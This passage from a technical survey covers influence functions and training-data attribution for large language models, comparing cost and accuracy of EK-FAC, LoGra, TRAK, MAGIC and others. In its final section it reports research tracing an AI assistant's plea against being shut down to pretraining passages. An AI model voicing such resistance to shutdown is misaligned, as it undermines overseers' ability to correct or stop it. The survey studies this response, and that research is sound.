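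Independence is only a rough approximation, and the "eigenvalue correction" corrects some of the resulting error. EK-FAC keeps the 16.8 million directions implied by the two factors but measures the curvature along each one from actual gradients. For this layer it stores two matrices of directions and one curvature value per weight, which is about 50 million numbers, or three per weight. A layer with four times as many outputs as inputs needs 5.25 numbers per weight. Choe and colleagues measured a total of 89 GB for a model with 8 billion parameters.

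EK-FAC ignores interactions between layers, and Grosse and colleagues also left out the attention weights, which control how much each token draws on the others. Its scores still agreed with the proximal Bregman response about as well as LiSSA's did. It was also orders of magnitude faster than LiSSA when there were several targets, because its factors need fitting only once per model.

But it does not reduce the number of backward passes. Grosse and colleagues were searching pretraining text, where recomputing every gradient for each question would take as much computation as training the model. They tried two ways to avoid this. First, they kept only the 10,000 passages that shared the most distinctive words with the question, which biases the search against passages related to it in meaning alone. Second, they computed each training gradient once and compared it with many questions while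 it was still in memory. To fit the questions' gradients in memory, they stored each gradient matrix as a sum of 32 products, each of two lists of numbers. For the 4,096 by 4,096 layer, that takes a sixty-fourth of the space, and the effect on the scores was negligible.

LoRA fine-tuning trains so few weights that a direct formula for the inverse becomes practical. *DataInf* (2023) replaces the Hessian with an average over the *n* training examples, each contributing the outer product of its gradient *g<sub>i</sub>* with itself. It then averages the inverses instead of inverting the average:

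$$H^{-1} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(I - \frac{g_i g_i^{\top}}{\lambda + g_i^{\top} g_i}\right)$$

Averaging the inverses gives a different result from inverting the average. Suppose there is one weight, two examples with squared gradients of 1 and 9, and damping of 1. The damped average is 6, and its inverse is 0.17, but the average of the two damped inverses, 1/2 and 1/10, is 0.3. Zhou and colleagues note that this error can grow with the square of the number of weights, so averaging the inverses is risky outside small LoRA matrices. Their own method shrinks the matrix by treating the columns of each LoRA gradient as independent samples, which is an idealised assumption. It then inverts the matrix with an iteration that roughly doubles the number of correct digits at each step.

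Methods that use a formula for the inverse still have to compute the gradients. Kachler and colleagues timed several methods on 10,000 candidates with a model of about 1 billion parameters. DataInf took 84 minutes, while plain gradient similarity took 23.

Plain gradient similarity leaves out the curvature, so it avoids computing the inverse. Grad-Dot measures this similarity at a single checkpoint, while TracIn sums it over several and has to repeat the backward passes at each one. With five checkpoints, TracIn would need 100,000 backward passes for the 20,000 pool and target examples.

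*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) measured how leaving out the curvature affects accuracy. It used the linear datamodeling score, the rank correlation between the outputs predicted from the influence scores and the actual outputs of models retrained on many random subsets of the data. On a small GPT-2 model, with compressed gradients of the same size, the score was 0.31 with curvature and 0.06 without it. Leaving out the curvature saves very little time once the gradients are on disk. Both versions took about 210 seconds to score the whole batch of targets, because loading the gradients took almost all of that time.

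### Making the gradients shorter

The other main approach is to compress every gradient before comparing it with anything. Random projection, the compression step in LESS, multiplies each gradient by a random matrix *P* with *k* rows, which leaves a list of *k* numbers. The influence formula then becomes

$$(P g_t)^{\top}\,(P H P^{\top})^{-1}\,(P g_z)$$

where *g<sub>t</sub>* and *g<sub>z</sub>* are the gradients on the target and the pool example, up to the usual difference in sign. If *k* is 4,000, the matrix to invert has 4,000 rows instead of 8 billion. The short gradients also fit on a disk, so this one step reduces the cost of curvature, storage and comparisons. TRAK, a method from 2023, works this way.

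The random matrix itself then takes up too much memory. With 4,000 rows and 8 billion columns, it would need 128 TB. TRAK ran out of memory on an 80 GB GPU when Choe and colleagues ran it on models with more than a billion parameters.

Compression also affects the ranking. In experiments with different projection sizes, the linear datamodeling score rose as the projection grew, as expected, but fell beyond a certain size. *TRAK* (2023) suggests that this is because a smaller projection also acts as regularisation, much as damping does. The best size was larger when the scores were averaged over more models.

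Too small a projection is a problem for a different reason, which *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) explains under simplifying assumptions. For a model with *d* parameters, projecting to *k* dimensions shrinks an example's influence on itself by a factor of about *k*/*d*, but shrinks the bound on the influence between unrelated examples only by the square root of that factor. If *k* is a hundredth of *d*, an example's influence on itself falls a hundredfold, while the noise from unrelated examples may fall only tenfold. A reliable ranking therefore needs *k* to be much larger than *d*/‖*β*\*‖², where *β*\* is the vector of true coefficients in the model under analysis. Methods for language models compress gradients by far more than a hundredfold. This may still work because, as Li and colleagues note, real gradients vary mostly along a small number of directions.

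Choe and colleagues avoided the huge random matrix with LoGra, which uses the same structure as EK-FAC. A layer's gradient for one token is the product of two lists, the layer's inputs and its output gradients, so LoGra compresses each list before multiplying them and never builds the full gradient. In the 4,096 by 4,096 layer, it might shorten each list to 64 numbers, giving a product with 64×64, or 4,096, entries instead of 16.8 million. The two projection matrices would hold about 524,000 numbers in total, whereas a single matrix that compressed the full gradient to the same length would hold 69 billion. For the whole 8-billion-parameter model, Choe and colleagues put the projection matrices at about 1 GB instead of 128 TB.

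They tested LoGra on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, with 1 billion tokens of web text and one A100 GPU. The table gives their measurements with LoGra's faster settings.

| Measurement | EK-FAC | LoGra |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation speed (tokens per second) | 1,740 in one stage, 419 in another | 4,696 |
| Disk space after preparation | 89 GB | 3.5 TB |
| Comparison speed (pairs per second) | 12.2 | 79,004 |
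| GPU memory during comparison | 75 GB | 15 GB |

At these speeds, the 75 million pairs in the running example would take EK-FAC 71 days and LoGra 16 minutes. LoGra would first need about 27 minutes to prepare the 15,000 pool examples, if each were 512 tokens long. EK-FAC is slower because it can't store full gradients, so it recomputes them for every batch of targets. The comparison somewhat favours LoGra, since EK-FAC handled only four targets at a time in this test. The compression that Grosse and colleagues used on their questions should let many more targets share each recomputed gradient.

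LoGra is fast but uses a lot of disk space, and Choe and colleagues report that it was slightly less accurate than EK-FAC in retraining tests on small models. Disk space also limited them to 1 billion tokens. They estimated that the same processors could handle more than 100 billion tokens with a petabyte (1,000 TB) of storage.

TrackStar also compresses each layer's gradient from both sides. It rescales the gradients with statistics from the optimiser, the algorithm that sets the size of each parameter's training step, and then scales each gradient to the same length so that examples with unusually large gradients don't dominate. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) applied it to a model with 8 billion parameters and a corpus of 365 million passages, or 160 billion tokens. The method builds an index of compressed gradients, estimates the curvature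 in one pass over the data, and compares each target with every candidate, so it doesn't need to filter candidates by shared words. Computation grows in proportion to the size of the model and of the dataset, and storage also grows with the dataset. LoGra used about 1.8 MB for each 512-token passage, and at that rate 365 million passages would need about 650 TB.

Li and colleagues' method, LoRIF, compresses the stored gradients further. LoGra leaves a small matrix for each layer, and LoRIF approximates this matrix by the product of two lists of numbers. A 512 by 512 matrix has 262,144 entries, while two lists of 512 have 1,024 in total. LoRIF also keeps only the strongest directions of curvature, because a full curvature matrix limits each layer's compressed gradient to roughly 100,000 entries. Both steps lose information, but they allow much larger projections. Li and colleagues found that,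 for a given amount of disk space, storing a larger projection less accurately improved the scores more than storing a smaller one more accurately.

Li and colleagues compared LoRIF with LoGra on a 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-3-7B, using 1,000 targets. Retraining a model of this size many times was infeasible, so they measured quality by taking one more training step on the top-ranked examples and recording how much the probability of the target response rose. The rise was 0.55% with LoGra, which used 1,639 GiB of disk and took 782 seconds. LoRIF came close at a small setting, with a rise of 0.50% using 81 GiB and 36 seconds, and clearly beat LoGra at a larger one, with a rise of 0.99% using 647 GiB and 470 seconds. They also ran LoRIF on a 70-billion-parameter model with 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. The preparation still includes a full gradient pass over the data, and they acknowledge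 that this can add substantial computation for models that train for only a few epochs.

### Using forward passes alone

A backward pass needs the intermediate values from every layer of the network, which take up a lot of GPU memory. *ZOIF* cites a 13-billion-parameter model for which computing gradients takes more than 12 times the memory of a forward pass, the calculation that only produces the loss. Its own method estimates everything from forward passes, in three steps:

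1. Shift all the parameters slightly in a random direction and see how much the loss on the target examples changes. Repeating this for 30 directions gives a rough estimate of the average target gradient.
2. Find the direction in which the inverse Hessian would turn that gradient, by solving a small optimisation problem with the same kind of trial shifts.
3. Compute the loss on each pool example twice, once at the current parameters and once after a small move in the direction from step 2. The difference, divided by the size of the move, gives the score, apart from its sign and a constant factor.

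The two-parameter model shows why step 3 works. With a target gradient of (1, 1) and curvatures of 4 and 0.1, the direction is (0.25, 10). The pool example has a gradient of (2, 1), so moving the parameters by 0.001 times this direction changes its loss by about 0.0105. Dividing by 0.001 gives 10.5, the same result as the gradient formula.

In tests with the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 and a pool of 200,000 examples, peak memory fell from 34 GB to 13 GB when both versions used the optimisation in step 2. With simpler approximations of the curvature, peak memory fell only from about 16 GB to 13 GB. Total running time barely changed because scoring the pool takes nearly all of it. The run took roughly 43 hours with gradients and 44 without.

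Step 1 is the weak point because 30 random directions capture little information about a gradient with billions of entries. The error bound in *ZOIF* grows with the square root of the number of parameters divided by the number of directions. The paper's experiments on models above 70 million parameters varied only the LoRA weights, so they don't show that the method works on all of a large model's weights.

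### What current software can handle

*dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source library that ran Grad-Dot, EK-FAC and EK-FAC's simpler predecessor, K-FAC, on models with up to 110 billion parameters, using four H200 GPUs with 141 GB of memory each. The library was on average 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competitor. For K-FAC and EK-FAC, part of that advantage came from compressing the curvature factors, which two of the three rival libraries did not do. Each timed run scored only 512 training sequences, so the result shows that the calculation fits on four GPUs at that model size, but not that anyone has scored a full dataset with a model that large.

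Part of the speed comes from choosing how to represent each gradient. The library can keep the inputs and output gradients for every token, or multiply them out into the full matrix. The dot product of two gradients is exactly the same either way. For a 512-token example in the 4,096 by 4,096 layer, the inputs and output gradients hold 4.2 million numbers in total, and the full matrix holds 16.8 million. Above 2,048 tokens, the full matrix is smaller.

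Which method takes less computation also depends on how many gradients are compared. According to Liu and colleagues' operation counts, comparing a single pair of 512-token examples takes about an eighth as much work with the lists as with the full matrices. Comparing 256 examples with 256 others takes about 26 times as much work with the lists, because the work of building each full matrix is spread over many comparisons. The library estimates the work both methods would take for each layer and picks the one that takes less.

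The other library, described in *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), lets users either store gradients or recompute them. One command saves compressed gradients to disk for later questions. Another scores the training data against a fixed set of targets as it streams through, and saves only the scores, so a dataset of any size needs little disk space and the gradients need no lossy compression. Quirke and colleagues recommend storing gradients for people with many questions. They measured gradient collection over 10 million tokens, for models with up to 12 billion parameters and on up to 16 A100 GPUs.

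### Paying again for new data and new models

Agarwal and Hakkani-Tür object that influence scores take a lot of computation and generalise poorly to new data. In the running example, the calculation produces a table of 75 million scores, none of them for example 15,001. Scoring that example with the formula requires another backward pass through the full model, however many examples have already been scored.

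What a new example costs depends on whether it belongs to the pool or to the target set, and on what the method keeps.

| Method | What it can keep | Work for a new target | Work for a new pool example |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiSSA | Solved vectors for the old targets | A new iterative solution, then gradients for the whole pool again | One backward pass |
| EK-FAC | Curvature factors | One backward pass, then gradients for the whole pool again | One backward pass |
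| TracIn, full gradients | Nothing from the pool | Gradients for the whole pool again at each checkpoint | One backward pass per checkpoint |
| DataInf | LoRA gradients, if they fit on disk | One backward pass | One backward pass |
| TRAK, LoGra, TrackStar, LoRIF | Compressed gradients | One backward pass per model | One backward pass per model |
| ZOIF | One direction for the whole target set | A new direction, then the whole pool again | Two forward passes |

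Compressed gradients solve much of the problem when the questions change but the pool stays the same. Grosse and colleagues had rejected saving gradients to disk because loading a full gradient takes longer than recomputing it, but a compressed gradient is faster to load than to recompute. Choe and colleagues quote cloud prices of $0.03 an hour for a terabyte of storage and $4 an hour for an A100. At those prices, keeping LoGra's 3.5 TB costs about $77 a month, while computing it again would take 59 GPU-hours, or about $237. Storage is therefore cheaper for anyone who expects a new set of targets within three months.

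Much less computation can be saved when the pool grows, because every method still has to run each new candidate through the target model. New examples also change the Hessian, though a few additions to a large pool should make little difference.

A new model is the worst case because changing the parameters changes every gradient. Gradients stored from the old version don't describe the new one, and a model of a different size doesn't even have the same parameters. Liu and colleagues let users reuse stored gradients for new targets and other attribution methods, but only if the checkpoint and gradient type match. This is a problem for choosing fine-tuning data, since the model changes as it trains on the chosen examples. Methods that score at several checkpoints, such as LESS, need a full pass at each one.

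One partial solution is to reuse the gradients that training already computes in its backward passes. Liu and colleagues' library can capture them without changing the training code, and it can drop low-scoring examples from a batch before the model updates. This adds little overhead, but the library can't score an example until training reaches it, and gradients from different batches come from different versions of the model.

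Gradient methods generalise well in the sense that they work on any text the model can process, without first needing training on similar examples. Kachler and colleagues recommend LESS or LoGra over their own learned estimator for arbitrary data sources, because the estimator is much less accurate on data unlike its training examples. Learned estimators and proxy models have the advantage of needing less computation for each new candidate.

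## Retraining experiments

A retraining experiment changes the training data, trains the model again, and compares the outcome with the one predicted from the influence scores. It is the most direct check on whether a score reflects cause and effect. Results range from almost perfect prediction to no better than chance, depending on the method, how much data the researchers removed, and what they measured afterwards.

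### Three ways to change the data

The simplest experiment is to retrain the model without one example, but the noise described earlier can easily hide the effect. A narrower version avoids this by dropping the example from a single training step and replaying all the other steps exactly.

A second design removes the top-ranked group of training examples in one run and a random group of the same size in another. A group's effect is easier to distinguish from noise, but the experiment tests only the top of the ranking and doesn't show which examples in the group mattered.

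The third design retrains the model on many random subsets of the pool. Each example's score is the predicted rise in a target's loss from removing that example, so the predicted loss for a subset is the original loss plus the scores of the removed examples. The linear datamodeling score is Spearman's rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses across subsets, usually averaged over many targets.

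In a hypothetical experiment, a pool contains four examples, A to D, with scores of 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2, and the model's loss on the target is 2.0. Each of four retraining runs leaves out two examples.

| Removed | Predicted loss | Predicted rank | Actual loss | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2.7 | 1 | 2.3 | 2 |
| A and C | 2.5 | 2 | 2.4 | 1 |
| B and D | 2.1 | 3 | 2.1 | 3 |
| C and D | 1.9 | 4 | 2.0 | 4 |

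Two ranks are off by one, so the squared differences add up to 2. With *n* subsets, Spearman's formula gives

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{4 \times 15} = 0.8$$

The score does not measure the size of the effects. Removing A and B raised the loss by 0.3 instead of the predicted 0.7, and a method whose predictions were ten times too large would get the same score. Random variation between training runs lowers the score. If the loss varied by 0.1 between runs on the same data, the swap at the top of the table could be due to chance.

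Linear datamodeling scores from different papers are hard to compare because the result depends on how much data each subset leaves out and on how the researchers handle randomness. (The retraining outcomes can also serve as training data: AirRep, a learned estimator, learns from them directly.)

### Early agreement and early doubts

Koh and Liang's 2017 paper made influence functions look reliable. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) cites it as one of several papers with near-perfect predictions of how changing the training data affects convex models such as logistic regression.

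According to *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025), *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) showed that influence estimates for neural networks can disagree with leave-one-out retraining, and that the agreement depends on the network's depth, the regularisation and the choice of test example. Epifano and colleagues replied in 2023 that part of the fragility came from how the test was designed.

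The dispute was hard to settle because, as Mlodozeniec and colleagues pointed out, a noisy test can make even a good score look bad. Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected squared error of a prediction into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f - f)^2\big] = \big(\hat f - \mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(f)$$

Here *f̂* is the predicted loss for some changed dataset, and *f* is the loss after one retraining run on it. Suppose the retrained loss averages 2.30 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a method predicts 2.32. The squared difference between the prediction and the average is 0.0004, and the variance between runs is 0.0025, so 86% of the expected squared error is noise that no method could predict.

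Recent experiments deal with the second part in one of two ways. Hong and colleagues reduce it by averaging over 50 models trained with different random seeds on each of 100 subsets, which takes 5,000 models per setting. Ilyas and Engstrom remove it by fixing the starting parameters and the data order. They therefore study how different data would change the result of one particular training run, rather than the average result across runs.

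### Differentiating through the training run

Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, gives each training example a weight of 1 and treats the final loss on a target as a function of those weights. It then computes that function's exact derivative through every step of the actual training run. Computing it requires no inverse Hessian and no assumption that training reached a minimum.

The calculation starts from the gradient of the target loss at the final parameters and works backwards through the training steps. At each step, it finds how the weights of the examples in that batch changed the parameters, and how much of that change remained after the later steps. Storing the model's state at every step would take too much memory, so the algorithm saves a few states and recomputes the others.

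The three-number mean from earlier shows how the effects carry forward. If the parameter starts at 0 and training takes two gradient steps of size 0.5 on the average loss for 1, 2 and 6, the parameter moves to 1.5 and then to 2.25. In the first step, extra weight on the 6 raises the parameter at a rate of 0.5 × 6/3 = 1. The second step halves that effect, because it raises a higher parameter by less, but the extra weight also adds a direct effect of 0.5 × 4.5/3 = 0.75. The total is 1.25, so MAGIC would predict that giving the 6 zero weight lowers the final parameter by 1.25. The actual fall is 1.42. Adding up only the direct effects, as TracIn does, gives 1.75.

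Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC on the image classifier ResNet-9 and two language models, including Gemma-2B, which they fine-tuned with LoRA on three instruction datasets and evaluated on multiple-choice exam questions. When they removed a random 1% of the training data, MAGIC's linear datamodeling score was 0.96 for ResNet-9 and 0.97 for Gemma-2B. Existing methods scored about 0.25 on ResNet-9 and no better than chance on Gemma-2B. MAGIC also predicted the losses themselves accurately, while the predictions from TRAK and EK-FAC were not of the right order of magnitude.

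Fixing the randomness favors MAGIC, which differentiates through the same run that the test repeats. Still, the result shows that a linear prediction from the training data can be nearly perfect in this fine-tuning setting, so the other methods' earlier failures came from poor approximations rather than from an unsolvable problem.

The accuracy declines as the share of removed data grows from 1% to 20%. Agarwal and Hakkani-Tür drop 70% of their pool, which is far above the tested range.

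MAGIC also has to repeat the backward calculation for each target, which takes as much computation as three to five training runs. For one test image, that took 15 minutes on an A100 GPU, while TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long. But their computation stays roughly constant as targets are added, while MAGIC's grows in proportion to their number. The 5,000 separate targets in the running example would take MAGIC the equivalent of 15,000 to 25,000 training runs, at least as many as retraining without each of the 15,000 pool examples in turn. Using the average loss over the target set as a single target would need only one backward calculation.

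Training must also be smooth, meaning that a small change in the weights changes the derivative only slightly. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth. A workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but MAGIC then can't measure the influence of the data used in those steps.

### Where the approximations lose accuracy

Hong and colleagues tested whether a better estimate of the Hessian gives better influence scores. It might not, because the influence formula is itself only a local approximation. They used networks small enough that they could compute the exact Hessian. They trained these networks to classify 8-by-8-pixel images of handwritten digits, then retrained them on random halves of the 1,617 training images.

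The ranking was consistent, with the exact Hessian scoring best or about equal best, followed by the Gauss-Newton Hessian, then a version of it without curvature between layers, then EK-FAC and finally K-FAC. The table shows how much each simplification contributed to the total drop in the linear datamodeling score for an eight-layer network.

| Simplification | After 10 epochs | After 100 epochs | After 1,000 epochs |
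|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 72% | 19% | 5% |
| Ignoring curvature between layers | 13% | 26% | 47% |
| Splitting each layer's curvature into two factors (EK-FAC) | −2% | 30% | 9% |
| Dropping the eigenvalue correction (K-FAC) | 18% | 24% | 39% |

A simplification that distorts the curvature matrix only slightly can still hurt the scores most. After 10 epochs, switching to the Gauss-Newton Hessian accounted for under 4% of the error in the matrix but 72% of the loss in score. This is a concern for language models, where early stopping and the Gauss-Newton Hessian are both standard.

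However, the experiment's results may not carry over to language models. Hong and colleagues tested no transformers, and they discarded very small eigenvalues instead of using damping. Sindlinger and colleagues found no clear improvement from the eigenvalue correction in GPT-2-type models, but they tested whether the scores found training text with a known property, not whether the scores predicted losses.

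A second source of error is the optimiser. Methods that follow the training run usually assume stochastic gradient descent (SGD), in which each step is the gradient times the learning rate. Most language models are trained with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and scales the step for each parameter separately. Removing an example therefore changes those averages and, through them, every later step. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) derived a version of the calculation that includes these effects. They compared it and the SGD version with the narrow leave-one-out test, in which the example is missing from only one step.

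| Model and data | Learning rate | Rank correlation, assuming SGD | Rank correlation, AdamW version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, digits | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Small convolutional network, digits | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instruction data | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
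| Llama 3.2-1B, instruction data | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Matching the optimiser and lowering the learning rate both helped in every case. Most of the remaining error came from treating the response to each parameter update as linear. This error accumulates over training, faster at a high learning rate, so scores are more accurate for examples that the model sees late in the run. This is consistent with Schioppa and colleagues' finding that predictions decay with further training.

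The Llama experiments are the closest to ordinary instruction fine-tuning. Even with the right optimiser, the correlation was only 0.28 at the highest learning rate tested, and many fine-tuning runs use higher rates.

### Removing the top of the ranking

Influence scores that predict individual losses poorly may still identify a group of training examples that matters. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, a team at Yale University tested this on grammar. They trained five 67-million-parameter models on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences, then tested them on 15 grammatical phenomena using pairs of sentences in which only one is correct, such as "Only Bill would ever complain" and "Even Bill would ever complain".

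For each phenomenon, the team used EK-FAC to rank the training sentences by how much they supported the model's preference for the correct sentence. They set aside the sentences that a filter identified as containing the construction, then removed the 60,000 highest-ranked of the others, about 2.5% of the corpus. Each retrained model started from the same parameters as the original and saw the remaining sentences in the same order. The team measured its accuracy on pairs not used in the ranking.

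They also retrained without two comparison groups of 60,000 sentences. One was random but matched for sentence length and word frequency, and the other had the most words in common with the test pairs. The table gives the average accuracy over the five models for four of the phenomena.

| Phenomenon | Full corpus | Without random group | Without word-overlap group | Without influential group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
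| Subject-verb agreement with regular and irregular plurals | 92.6% | 93.1% | 93.0% | 89.9% |
| Determiner-noun agreement ("this mouse") | 94.1% | 94.2% | 94.2% | 85.6% |
| "Ever" after "only" | 81.9% | 83.9% | 82.4% | 42.0% |
| Reflexives in sentences like "It's herself who Karen criticized" | 55.4% | 50.7% | 58.7% | 6.3% |

Removing the influential group lowered scores more than removing the random one in all 75 comparisons, by 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing a phenomenon's own influential sentences lowered its score by a median of 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 when another phenomenon's were removed.

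This is strong evidence that the selected sentences, as a group, caused part of what the models had learned, but it doesn't show that the scores predict the size of an effect. The largest drops, which tended to occur where the original models were weakest, need careful interpretation. Guessing would give 50%, so a model that scores 6.3% on reflexives systematically prefers the wrong sentence, which forgetting the rule alone would not explain. The team suggests that in such cases the removal may only shift the model's preferences about the templates behind the test sentences.

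The choice of 60,000 sentences was arbitrary, but the team also tried 20,000 for two phenomena. For determiner-noun agreement, the 20,000 produced an extra drop of 5.4 points, compared with 8.6 for the 60,000. A third of the sentences accounted for more than half of the effect, as we would expect if the ranking were also informative within the group.

To check the influence scores, the team trained 275 models, which took about 5,700 hours on H100 GPUs. Computing the scores took 190 hours on less powerful L40S GPUs.

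### When deleting the examples changes little

The same kind of experiment gave a very different result for chatbot behaviour. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and studied whether they declined to answer unanswerable questions. They used EK-FAC to rank the fine-tuning examples and selected the 2.5% ranked most helpful and the 2.5% ranked most harmful. They then retrained the models after deleting one of these groups, doubling its weight, or keeping its instructions and rewriting its responses.

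Influence scores are meant to predict the effects of deleting or doubling training examples, but these effects were unstable and sometimes went in the wrong direction. Weighting the examples differently didn't produce a consistent pattern either. Rewriting the same examples so that their responses declined to answer worked much better. Rewriting the helpful examples this way raised the share of unanswerable questions that the largest model declined from 47% to 60%. Rewriting the harmful ones raised it to 63%, while rewriting random examples raised it only to 50%.

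Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment on refusals of dangerous requests, again with the largest model. The table gives the model's scores on HarmBench, one of their safety tests, where it scored 0.841 with the original data.

| Change to the fine-tuning data | Helpful examples | Harmful examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Double the weight | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
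| Rewrite to encourage refusal | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite to discourage refusal | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

Contrary to the prediction, doubling the weight of the "helpful" examples lowered the score and doubling the weight of the "harmful" ones raised it. Rewriting responses to discourage refusal had a large effect even on random examples, because the rewrites gave the model something new to learn. Influence selection accounts for only the difference between 0.416 and 0.631. That difference nearly vanished on WildJailbreak, another safety test, where the scores were 0.334 for the helpful examples and 0.346 for the random ones.

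Rewriting examples suggests that the ranking finds ones relevant to the behaviour, even when removing them has little effect. But Luo and colleagues point out that rewriting doesn't test the influence formula, because it replaces the gradient from which the score was computed.

In July 2026, Rosser and Lee reported similarly disappointing results in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They tried to remove traits that OLMo models pick up in fine-tuning, such as bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, or telling users that their feelings are valid. They used many attribution methods to find the examples that seemed responsible, but filtering those examples out and retraining often had very little effect.

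Poor approximations may explain some of this. Luo and colleagues used EK-FAC, which did no better than chance in Ilyas and Engstrom's fine-tuning test. But even with perfect scores, removing the top 2.5% of examples might have little effect if the remaining data, or the model's earlier training, produce the same behaviour. The grammar models were trained from random parameters on a single corpus, which may be why deletion worked so much better there. Running MAGIC on the same chatbot behaviours would help to separate the two explanations. If it accurately predicted a tiny effect, that would mean deletion was the wrong intervention to test.

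Even exact measurements of influence can also disappoint people who expect the most influential examples to be the ones that logically support an answer. Matelsky, Ungar and Kording (2024), in *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning*, avoided approximation by fine-tuning Phi-3, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, on one example at a time and measuring how the probability of other sentences changed. After training on "A is bigger than B" and "B is bigger than C", the model was equally likely to produce "A is bigger than C" and "C is bigger than A". When the same facts were in its prompt, it got the order right.

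### Models too large to retrain

The largest model retrained in these experiments has 7 billion parameters, and those runs covered only fine-tuning. Most researchers could not repeat the grammar experiment on a much larger model, so they have to judge from small models whether the scores would be accurate for larger ones.

There is some support for retraining small models in place of large ones. The Yale team cites Khaddaj, Engstrom and Madry (2025), who found that changes in training data tend to affect small and large models in correlated ways. But the team also notes Grosse and colleagues' finding that the influential text for larger models shares fewer words with the question, so the examples that matter may change with model size. The one-step test that Li and colleagues used needs much less computation than retraining, but it measures the effect of training on the examples once more,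 not what the model would have been like without them.

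## Which training examples rank highest, and are they the right ones?

Most people who use influence scores never retrain a model. They read the top-ranked examples and judge whether they make sense. An example can make sense because its content matches the model's response or because training on it helped produce that response, and often only one of these is true.

### The top of the list in large models

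When a model is too large to retrain, the only result is usually a list of passages. Grosse and colleagues estimated how much each pretraining passage had raised the probability of a given response to a prompt, then read the passages with the highest scores. One response was the plea against shutdown from the first section, in which an AI assistant wrote that it enjoyed living and learning. The assistant was a fine-tuned model, but they scored only passages from the pretraining data.

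For a model with 810 million parameters, the top 20 passages all shared short strings of words with the response but had little to do with its meaning. One was a history of bishops in the American colonies, and another was a report on an Israeli coalition government that had "no right to continue existing". The top passages for a model with 52 billion parameters shared few words with the response. The first was a scene from a novel in which a ship's computer called Hal pleads with the crew to stay, and the second described a man dying of thirst who meets a snake. Grosse and colleagues report that the connection between influential passages and the response generally becomes more abstract as models grow. For some of the more sophisticated behaviours, sensible passages appeared only with the largest models.

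The scores were heavy-tailed and roughly followed a power law, but no small group of passages accounted for most of the total influence. Suppose, for example, that ten million passages had positive scores that fell with the square root of their rank. The first passage would score 1,000 times as high as the one ranked millionth, but the top ten together would account for less than 0.1% of the total. Grosse and colleagues conclude that models don't usually produce their responses by memorising a few passages. The spread of influence also means that someone who reads only ten passages sees very little of the total.

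Word order mattered more than a human reader would expect. When Grosse and colleagues reversed the order of the key phrases, a passage's influence fell almost to zero. For instance, a passage that names a country and then its capital might have almost no influence on a response that names the capital first, although both state the same fact.

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) used the same method to compare reasoning with recall. The study covered two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and a sample of 5 million pretraining documents of 512 tokens each. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 mathematical ones. The mathematical questions asked for the slope of a line, the solution of a linear equation, or the result of two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7. Memory limits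 kept the number of questions small.

For the factual questions, the top 500 documents for each question (the top 0.01%) included the answer 55% of the time with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. The larger model's questions were more obscure. For example, one asked when the Beinecke Library opened. For the mathematical questions, the top 500 almost never included the answer, even spread over several documents. Text that shows how to do the calculation ranked high instead. For the 20 questions about slopes, the top 100 documents included a formula or code for calculating a slope in 16 cases with the smaller model and in all 20 with the larger one.

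The full rankings show the same pattern. A document's score on one slope question predicted its score on another with different numbers well, while scores on different factual questions were mostly unrelated. Ruis and colleagues tested whether similar wording was the cause by writing control questions that looked like the mathematical ones but needed no reasoning. These mostly showed no such correlation. Individual documents also had less influence on the mathematical responses, per unit of information in the response, than on the factual ones.

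Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models had learned procedures and were not retrieving stored answers. They acknowledge that documents with the worked answers might instead be highly influential but so rare that the sample missed them. However, a keyword search of part of the sample found the answer to at least one reasoning step for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, in documents that did not reach the top 500. This evidence is weaker for slopes and equations, where the search found answers to only three steps.

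In the larger model, influence was slightly more concentrated in the top-ranked documents for mathematical questions than for factual ones. This was unexpected, because learning a general procedure should spread influence across more documents. The result may be noise, since the top document for the question with the most concentrated influence was unrelated to that question.

### What reading a ranking can establish

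A ranking can identify a particular passage in the training data, which is enough for some purposes. If a developer suspects that a model has memorised the answers to a test and finds those answers near the top, they have good reason to check properly. Not finding them is weaker evidence, because a search may not cover all the training data. Ruis and colleagues searched a sample, and Grosse and colleagues searched only part of the pretraining text, so both may have missed passages more influential than any they read.

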